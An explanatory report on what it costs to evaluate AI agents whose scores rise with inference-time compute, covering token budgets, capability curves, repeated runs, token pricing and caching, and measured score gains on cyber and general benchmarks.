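# The cost of evaluating AI systems whose performance scales with inference-time compute

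## What does it mean for performance to scale with inference-time compute?

Inference-time compute, often called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while working on a task. It is separate from the computation used in training, which the developer pays for once. Performance scales with inference-time compute if a model, with no further training, solves more problems when allowed to work on each one for longer. Such a model's test score depends on both the model and how much compute the tester lets it use, so a tester who wants to know what the model can do with a lot of compute has to pay for that compute.

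The subject dates largely from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Before then, a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalls in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed in a chart that o1's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics exam, rose steadily with the compute used per problem. In a post on the day of the release, quoted on the reference page *o1* (2024), Brown wrote that o1 thought for seconds and that OpenAI wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. In February 2025, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) still described many techniques as reaching plateaus that extra compute could not overcome, though OpenAI had by then shown its o3 model using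 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model. That November, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) announced a coding model that had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished the video game Portal on its own in a day for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Brown says in his lecture that the longest-running systems of 2026 work for days or weeks.

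### Agents, runs and cyber tasks

Models that work for hours do so as agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool, such as one that runs commands on a computer, reads the result and chooses its next step, until it submits an answer or someone stops it. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

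A run (called a trajectory or rollout in some papers) is one independent attempt by an agent at one task. An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so evaluators repeat each task. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do on their own, makes six runs per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Cybersecurity tests make good illustrations because a program can check the result. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the agent solves a self-contained security puzzle by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent must complete many linked steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs both. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) uses 71 of AISI's CTFs, each scored as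 solved or not, and a range called The Last Ones, scored by the share of its 32 steps that the agent completes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete that range.

### What a budget limits

Evaluators need to cap spending because an agent can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing and keep going. They usually set the cap in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for. A token budget is the number of tokens an agent may use in one run before the evaluator stops it.

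The token count grows faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads the history of the run at every step. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens of commands and results per step, the record of its work is 200,000 tokens long after 200 steps, but the model has processed about 20 million. McFadyen and colleagues count every token processed toward the budget, whether it is input, output or reasoning. Some published evaluations limit only output tokens, so the same stated limit can allow very different amounts of processing.

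AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the institute's testing software Inspect, also describes caps on clock time, working time (which excludes waiting for busy servers), messages, money, and turns (one turn is one call to the model). These caps do not convert easily into one another. To compare them on a common scale, McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that a 250-turn cap on one software benchmark let an agent use up to about 16 million tokens, and a 3.3-hour cap on another let it use up to about 7.3 million. A run ends when it reaches any of its caps, and Inspect then scores what the agent has produced so far, nearly always as incorrect.

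### One long run or several runs

An evaluator with more compute can make each run longer or add more runs. Lengthening a run uses the compute serially, so each step builds on earlier ones and the agent has time to notice a mistake and recover from it. Parallel compute is divided among several independent runs.

OpenAI's o1 announcement reported that parallel runs raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when the most common of 64 answers counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 answers. Parallel runs always need a way to choose among the answers. In a CTF, the flag shows which runs succeeded, so evaluators can report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For example, if each run had an independent 20% chance of success, five runs would give 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

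If an agent has no chance of completing a task in one run, it will also fail in five, and such tasks are common. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More runs of the same length would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

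According to Brown, a single chain of reasoning eventually takes too long, while parallel attempts finish sooner but use compute less efficiently. Each attempt must also be long enough. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to get through a cyber range will not get through it in ten separate runs of 3 million each. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget ten ways helped only once each share was large enough for the agent to make progress.

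The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, can limit long serial runs. The smallest window among the models in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment held 200,000 tokens, which the hypothetical agent above would fill at step 200. Context compaction lets a run continue by replacing its earlier parts with a summary. In their experiment, the model wrote a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. AISI's *Compaction*, another page of the Inspect manual, describes the procedure. The original instructions stay in place, and the summary covers the task, the current state, important discoveries and next steps. At the next compaction, the model summarizes only from the previous summary onwards. The agent can also save notes to files before compaction. Summaries lose detail, so how far a run can usefully go depends on what the model keeps. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max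 specifically to work across many context windows using compaction.

### The capability curve

A capability curve is measured performance plotted against the compute allowed. Evaluators do not need a separate experiment for every budget. They let each run continue to a high cap and record the token count at which it first succeeded. A run that found the flag after 3 million tokens then counts as a failure at every smaller budget and as a success from 3 million up. In the notation of McFadyen and colleagues, run $i$ has a final score $s_i$ and first reaches it after $\kappa_i$ tokens, so its score at budget $t$ is

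$$S_i(t) = s_i \text{ if } \kappa_i \le t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The capability curve is the average of $S_i(t)$ over all runs.

Such curves usually have a logarithmic budget axis, on which every doubling of the budget covers the same distance. A curve that is straight on this axis is log-linear, meaning that every doubling adds the same number of points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates on AISI's cyber tasks roughly followed this pattern in tests the institute ran with the security company Irregular.

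When gains are log-linear, the compute required grows exponentially with the score. For example, a hypothetical agent scores 30% at 1 million tokens per run and gains 4 points with each doubling. Gaining 20 points takes five doublings, so the agent reaches 50% at 32 million tokens. Another 20 points would take 32 times as many tokens, or about a billion per run.

Every such curve must eventually flatten, if only because scores cannot exceed 100%. A plateau is the part of the curve where more compute adds little or nothing to the score. Under the working definition used by McFadyen and colleagues, a curve has plateaued if it gains less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling before the cap. The invented agent gains about 13 points per tenfold increase. Evaluators could once count on an early plateau in cyber tests because many models lost track of their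 work or failed to recover from errors, so a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular saw this change with the frontier models of November 2025.

### Lower bounds and failed runs

If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score at the cap is a lower bound on what the model can do. Under the counting rule above, more tokens can only add successes. The rule matters because someone who has to rely on an agent's last answer, with no way to check it, may be worse off after a longer run. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a correct answer and then abandon it. This problem hardly arises with CTFs, since finding the flag settles the task.

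A run scores zero whether the cap cut it off or it went wrong. In the first case, the agent may have been on its way to the answer, and a larger budget would show whether it was. In the second, a larger budget may only make the failure more expensive. Ronacher (2026) describes an extreme case in *Astra for Coding*. He set GPT-6 Astra to build a variant of Python, left the workflow entirely to the model, and after 35 hours and around 4 billion tokens had a lot of code but, in his judgment, nothing of value.

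Evaluators can separate the two by recording why each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues did this in an experiment with oracle feedback, where the agent learns after each submission whether its answer is correct. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 39% of the unsolved runs had exhausted their token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems, only about 1% had, and the rest ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. A run can also fail because the task is broken, which Anthropic warns is the usual explanation when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many runs.

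### Time horizon and elicitation

Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. This affects one of the most common measures of AI progress, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes for a 50% success rate. METR times human experts on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they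 complete.

If a token cap ends runs on eight-hour tasks early, those runs count as failures, so the fitted success curve falls at shorter task lengths and the estimated time horizon is too short. METR therefore checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens. AISI publishes a cyber time horizon at 80% success and states the budget it used, 2.5 million tokens.

The budget is one part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. The choice of scaffold is another, and METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. Poor elicitation can flatten a capability curve by itself. An agent that manages its context badly, or reaches its turn cap long before its token cap, stops improving for reasons that may have little to do with the model. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold, so they treat their results, including the flat curves,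 as a conservative lower bound.

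## What goes into the cost of one evaluation?

A single run is usually cheap, even with a high token or turn limit, but evaluations get expensive because they need many runs. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run on its cyber tasks, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular, which capped its runs at 1,000 turns instead, spent an average of under $1 per run on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

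For one model tested in one way, the usage bill is

$$\text{cost} = \text{tasks} \times \text{runs per task} \times \text{tokens per run} \times \text{price per token}$$

where the last two factors are averages. As an illustration, take an evaluator who gives a model five runs at each of 71 CTFs (the number in McFadyen and colleagues' set) and pays $10 a run. The bill is 71 × 5 × $10, or $3,550 per model. Eight models would cost $28,400, and testing each of them with a second scaffold would double that to $56,800.

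The average run costs so much less than the maximum partly because a run stops once the agent finds the flag. Failed runs tend to continue to the cap, so their share of the cost grows as the cap rises. For example, if an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs, after 3 million tokens on average, and the rest reach the cap without succeeding, its average run uses 4.4 million tokens with a cap of 10 million. With a cap of 50 million, the average is 12.4 million, and about four fifths of those tokens go to failed runs.

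### Why evaluators repeat runs

A single run says little about how often an agent succeeds at a task. If the true success rate is *p*, an estimate from *n* runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If an agent solves a task half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 22 percentage points with five runs and 11 with twenty. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and so costs four times as much. Averaging over many tasks also reduces the error, so with five runs on each of 71 such tasks, variation between runs gives the overall score a standard error of less than 3 points.

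Evaluators can still miss rare successes, which matter when the task is dangerous. If an agent succeeds one time in ten, five runs will all fail 59% of the time. Successes that come late in a run are also expensive to find. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute considered its samples large enough to show that success rates rise with the budget, but too small to estimate those rates precisely.

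Repeats also show how consistent an agent is. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models three runs each at 36 AI research tasks, such as speeding up a program, and scored the results from 0 to 1. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.122 when only the best of the three runs counted, but 0.237 when the three were averaged. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but less reliably. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs on Hugging Face, gives a starker example from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all of eight runs.

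The same survey estimates the cost of this kind of checking on a large scale. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models. That is less than $2 per run, but the total covered only one attempt at each task. Eight attempts at each task would have cost about $320,000.

### Input, cached and output tokens

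Providers charge different prices for input tokens, which are the text the model reads, and output tokens, which are the text it writes, including its reasoning. Output costs several times more. If the model has recently read the same text, the provider can reuse stored calculations, and many providers charge much less for this cached input. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5's prices per million tokens as $1.25 for input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output.

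The discount matters a great deal for agents, because most of what they process is text they have already read. The hypothetical agent in the previous section processed about 20 million tokens, of which only 200,000 were new. If the model wrote half of the new tokens and ran at GPT-5's prices, the 100,000 output tokens cost $1. Reading the 200,000 new tokens for the first time costs $0.25, and rereading the rest from the cache costs about $2.50, so the run costs less than $4. Ignoring the cache discount would raise the estimate to about $26, and charging all 20 million tokens at the output price would raise it to $200.

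A widely repeated figure for cyber tests came from the last of these calculations. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber range The Last Ones, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) put the cost at $12,500 per run, or $125,000 for all ten. That is $125 per million tokens, and *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) points out that this was the model's price for output tokens. Input tokens cost $25 per million.

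In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85. Those models' list prices, $5 for input and $25 for output, are a fifth of Mythos Preview's. If Mythos Preview used the same mix of tokens, its runs would have cost about $425 each, so the $12,500 estimate was probably around 29 times too high. Crosley found no published price for any run that completed the range, so the $425 is only a rough guide.

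The Opus runs cost $85 for 100 million tokens, or $0.85 per million, which is far below even the input price. This makes sense only if nearly all the tokens were cached. For example, 97 million cached tokens at a tenth of the input price, 2 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $83.50.

Some published totals leave out the discount for cached input tokens. Li, Ming and colleagues charged every input token at full price because they were unsure how each provider's caching worked. Li, Yang and colleagues did the same to compare models on equal terms. Both sets of figures are therefore higher than what an evaluator who gets the discount would pay.

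Another approach is to build the price differences into the budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a budget of 5 million weighted tokens to label millions of items. A cached token counts as a tenth of an ordinary input token, and an output token counts as two. This follows spending more closely than a plain token count, but it still undercounts output, which costs five times as much as input on the Opus models and eight times as much on GPT-5.

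### How much the bill varies between models

The same test can cost tens or hundreds of times more with one model than with another. General AgentBench, by Li, Ming and colleagues (second row below), has 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use.

| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cheapest model | Most expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range (AISI) | One run of 100 million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, about $85 |
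| General AgentBench (Li, Ming and colleagues) | One pass through all tasks | gpt-oss-120B, $5.70 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, $3,569 |
| AI research tasks (Li, Yang and colleagues) | One run at an average task | LongCat-2.0, $3.90 | Claude Opus 4.7, $89.90 |
| Labelling millions of items (Sonthalia and colleagues) | One run at an average task | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $0.22 | Claude Opus 5, $29.02 |

The cheap models are often weaker, but not always. AISI also compared costs on shorter cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

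The cost of an evaluation depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had identical prices when Li, Ming and colleagues tested them, but a pass through General AgentBench cost $342 with GPT-5 and $3,569 with Gemini. The whole difference came from the number of tokens they used. Most of it arose on 50 software-engineering tasks, which cost $3,253 with Gemini and $146 with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 solved more of them. On the AI research tasks, GLM-5.2 used 29.4 million tokens per task and GPT-5.5 used 3.2 million, but GLM-5.2 cost only twice as much because its tokens were cheaper.

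The scaffold also affects how many tokens a model uses. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites tests in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent configurations. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. Because of comparisons like this, some evaluators report the cost per success as well as the total.

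### When more reasoning costs less

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that choosing a low setting can raise the cost of an evaluation, even though it normally means fewer output tokens per step. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses.

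| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own model. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

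With the Provider Adapter, the cost fell at every step up in reasoning, while the score barely changed. With the Standard harness, the maximum setting cost about half as much as no reasoning and scored 27.5 points higher. The low setting was an exception there, as it was cheaper than medium and had the worst score. Cost probably fell generally because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves, and every move requires another call in which the model rereads its notes or history.

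The better scaffold also saved money. On games solved with both harnesses at the same setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. ARC Prize now reports both results, because the Standard harness compares models through a common interface and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

### Models, checkpoints and test conditions

Each additional setting or scaffold means paying for the whole test again. The twelve results in the table above, all for one model, cost about $358,500 in total.

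Extra experimental conditions can cost more than the main test. Li, Yang and colleagues spent about $100,000 on inference. Their main comparison took 756 runs, including 108 with Claude Opus 4.7 that cost about $9,700, based on its average cost per run. The average costs reported for five of the seven models imply about $16,000 for those five, and neither of the other two cost more than Opus. The main comparison therefore cost less than $36,000. Most of the remaining money went on further experiments, in which the researchers changed the scaffold, passed on lessons from other tasks, or erased an agent's memory partway through a run.

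The budget can be one of the conditions an evaluation varies. Li, Ming and colleagues measured how scores changed with longer runs by starting every task from scratch at each of five budgets. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this cost $1,913, compared with $247 for one ordinary pass through the benchmark. Their test of parallel runs, with up to four attempts per task, cost $970, about four times as much as the single pass. McFadyen and colleagues avoid paying separately for each budget by deriving the whole capability curve from the same long runs.

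On a fixed budget, an evaluator who adds conditions has less money left for repeat runs. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants ask users about preferences that will matter later. The researchers ran each of the 640 combinations of eight models, four test versions and 20 simulated users once, with reruns for only two models. Assistants seemed to get worse at applying users' answers when they were required to ask more questions, but with single trials, the researchers could not treat that drop as a measured effect.

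Developers also test checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, which multiplies the cost further. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia family, or 2,464 in all. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers who studied this case found that evaluating every checkpoint could cost more than training the models. Pythia's models are small, so the balance is different for a frontier model, but a developer tracking a dangerous capability during training still has to pay for each test.

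### Costs outside tokens

Each agent run also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent cannot affect anything else. One copy of The Last Ones simulates about 20 machines, so running ten copies at once would require about 200. Tasks that involve training models need graphics processors (GPUs) as well. In OpenAI's MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 data-science competitions and has a GPU for 24 hours in each, or 1,800 GPU-hours in total. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* prices those hours at $2,700, about half of the roughly $5,500 it cost to test OpenAI's o1-preview once.

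Grading costs almost nothing in a CTF, where a program checks the flag, but it can be expensive when the answer is a long piece of work. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, and a second model grades each attempt against a detailed list of criteria. According to the same survey, an attempt by o1 cost about $400 per paper, and grading it with a small model cost $66. Grading it with o1 would have cost about $830, about twice as much as the attempt. Some tests also need other models during the run. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to play the user, and both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to process the assistant's questions.

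Labor is another expense. To find out how well humans do on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Specialists built AISI's cyber ranges, and experts wrote a reference solution for each of the 36 AI research tasks. Staff also have to maintain the sandboxes, look into failed runs and repair broken tasks. The usage bills in this section do not include their pay.

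Long runs also delay the results. The AI research tasks had time limits of 2 to 12 hours. GPT-5.5 was one of the quickest models, averaging 70 minutes per run, but its 108 runs would still have taken more than five days if done one after another. Running them in parallel is faster, but it requires more sandboxes and a provider that can handle all the requests.

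## How much do scores change when the budget is raised?

The effect depends on the benchmark and the size of the original budget. In a June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues raised budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity beyond what published evaluations typically allow. The average gain ranged from 0.3 to about 12 percentage points.

The study covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The agent could run code on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. It had no tools on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert questions from many disciplines.

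Every model used the same simple scaffold, ReAct, and made ten runs at each task. In five runs it received oracle feedback on its submissions, and in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. With 398 tasks, there were about 24,000 runs in total. The token caps were 5 million for HLE, 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million for the rest. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second model ended the run if it judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

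### How the study measures a gain

The aggregate curve for $N$ runs is the average of the run scores $S_i(t)$ defined earlier:

$$S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t).$$

For tasks scored as solved or not, $S_{\text{agg}}(t)$ is the share of runs that found a correct answer within $t$ tokens. The gain from raising the budget from $a$ to $b$ is $S_{\text{agg}}(b) - S_{\text{agg}}(a)$. If 50 of 100 runs succeed within 1 million tokens and another 12 succeed by 10 million, the gain is 12 points. Extra tokens can never lower this score, so the method cannot detect cases where extra compute makes answers worse.

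### Gains beyond typical budgets

To find typical budgets, the researchers reviewed 61 published sources, 42 of which gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they estimated the top of the published range from time and turn limits and measured gains from there, so the starting points are approximate.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
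|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, so that the gains can be compared. TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points when the budget rose by only 37%. If scores kept rising at that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, although the study did not test TerminalBench beyond 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the clearest case of a weak response, since more than 600 times as many tokens added a third of a point.

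The figures after ± show the spread between models. On FrontierMath and HLE, the spread is nearly as large as the average, so some models gained far more than others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

The FrontierMath result is also fragile because it is based on only twelve tasks. Each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about 1.4 more tasks solved. Newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

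### Why AISI also reports a 25% gain

In July, AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. That improvement seems to conflict with gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the starting budget. Published budgets for these benchmarks already reach about 7 million and 16 million tokens, so they capture most of the improvement between 1 million and 10 million.

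The 25% also appears to be a relative increase rather than 25 percentage points. AISI gives a similar figure, about 22%, for HLE between 1 million and 5 million tokens, which cannot mean 22 points on average if the whole gain from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was 11.9 points. On the two software benchmarks, the models averaged about 66% at the full budgets. If that was 25% better than at 1 million tokens, they scored about 53% there. Stopping software runs at 1 million tokens would then miss about 13 points, compared with about 1 point at the top of the published range.

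### What improves between model generations

AISI also says that newer models benefit more from additional compute. To see what had improved, McFadyen and colleagues split progress into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes a single lucky success. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

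For each part, the researchers fitted a regression of the form

$$y = \alpha + \beta_{\text{gen}}\,g + \beta_{\text{pass}}\,\pi + \beta_{\text{int}}\,g\pi + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the outcome for one model on one task, and $g$ is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are 1 apart. The task's typical success rate across models is $\pi$, which is higher for easier tasks. Because $g$ and $\pi$ are centered on their averages, $\beta_{\text{gen}}$ estimates the difference between the oldest and newest model on a task of average difficulty. For efficiency, $y$ is the base-10 logarithm of the token count, so a coefficient of −0.3 means about half as many tokens. The efficiency version also allows for some tasks taking more tokens than others.

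The table converts these coefficients into changes from the oldest model to the newest. It includes AISI's CTFs, which ten models attempted with a cap of 50 million tokens.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | No clear change |
| AISI's CTFs | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| HLE | +18.8 | +22.3 | No clear change |
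| HealthBench | +9.7 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach grew on every benchmark and reliability grew on all but one, while token savings were less consistent. On SWE-Bench Pro, newer models solved few tasks that older models could not, but they were more reliable on the tasks both could solve.

The coefficient $\beta_{\text{int}}$ shows whether progress was greater on hard or easy tasks. For reach on TerminalBench, it is −0.383. The estimated improvement is 24.8 + 0.3 × 38.3, or about 36 points, on a task with a success rate 30 points below average, and about 13 points on a task with a success rate 30 points above average. Reach also grew most on harder tasks in FrontierMath and the CTFs, but not in HLE or HealthBench. Some of this pattern is unavoidable because older models had already solved many of the easy tasks, so there was little room for improvement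 on them.

The efficiency figures might understate progress, since newer models also solve harder tasks that take more tokens. In a check limited to tasks that every model could solve, the saving grew slightly on TerminalBench, to 39%, and on SWE-Bench Pro, to 22%, but shrank to 60% on the CTFs and 37% on HealthBench. FrontierMath had too few such tasks for the check.

AISI's statement about newer models holds on only some of these benchmarks. On the CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models' scores tended to rise more steeply with budget once the models had started to solve tasks. On HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, steepness had little to do with release date.

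*EdgeBench* (2026) provides separate evidence that newer models use compute better. It measures how much agents improve their results over two hours on 18 tasks. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. Newer models did not always submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best.

### Newer models that do worse

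Average scores hide declines on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Some of this is probably due to chance, since success rates based on a few runs per task are imprecise.

Some overall scores decline too. *AutoLab* (2026) uses the same scaffold to compare four pairs of older and newer models on 36 research and engineering tasks. Three of the newer models made modest gains, but Qwen 3.6 Plus scored lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus, by 0.09 on the average of three runs and by 0.12 on the best run.

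A model that uses more tokens does not necessarily complete more of a benchmark. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a 120-task benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 796 million tokens and the older Gemini 3.7 Flash used about 486 million, but Gemini 3.8 Flash completed less. Even in the trial that let agents revise their work after feedback, it fully completed 14 tasks, compared with 19 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

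### When agents gain nothing from a larger budget

Raising a token cap helps only if the agent uses the extra tokens. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with a budget of 8 million tokens. The capability curve was still rising at that budget, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed in a preliminary measurement.

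One possible reason is that the agent knew how many tokens it had left. METR notes that an agent running low on tokens might rush to submit its answers near the cap, which would make the curve rise there. With a higher cap, it might submit the same answers later. METR also suspects that the agents would do moderately better if their instructions discouraged them from giving up early.

METR ran the test mainly to compare scaffolds. Opus 4.5 did about as well with ReAct as with Claude Code. GPT-5 did no better with Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, than with METR's Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant.

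This is mildly reassuring about McFadyen and colleagues' decision to use only a ReAct scaffold. But GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the scaffold, so a benchmark that looks unresponsive to a larger budget in their study might respond with a different scaffold.

Their agents also left much of the budget unused. After each submission, a prompt invited the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. But without feedback, every run on HealthBench, 92% on SWE-Bench Pro and 66% on TerminalBench ended because the agent repeated answers. HealthBench's curve may therefore be flat because the agents ran out of new answers, and 10 million tokens of useful work might still have helped.

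Agents can also spend a large budget on an approach that can't improve results much further. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents that try to improve another model by training it further. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. On the harder AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents spent the extra compute refining their initial strategy, but the harder task required a different one.

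In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), harder tasks gained more points of accuracy, mainly because they had more room to improve. Using 15 to 20 times as much compute as a single chain of reasoning raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy tasks, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones. Easy tasks started at 94.4%, so they could gain at most 5.6 points. The extra compute removed about 39% of the errors on easy tasks, 18% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones.

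### When longer reasoning lowers the score

More compute can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks designed to elicit this effect. In one, the model reads that someone has two items, such as an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant mathematical statements. It then has to count the items. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer.

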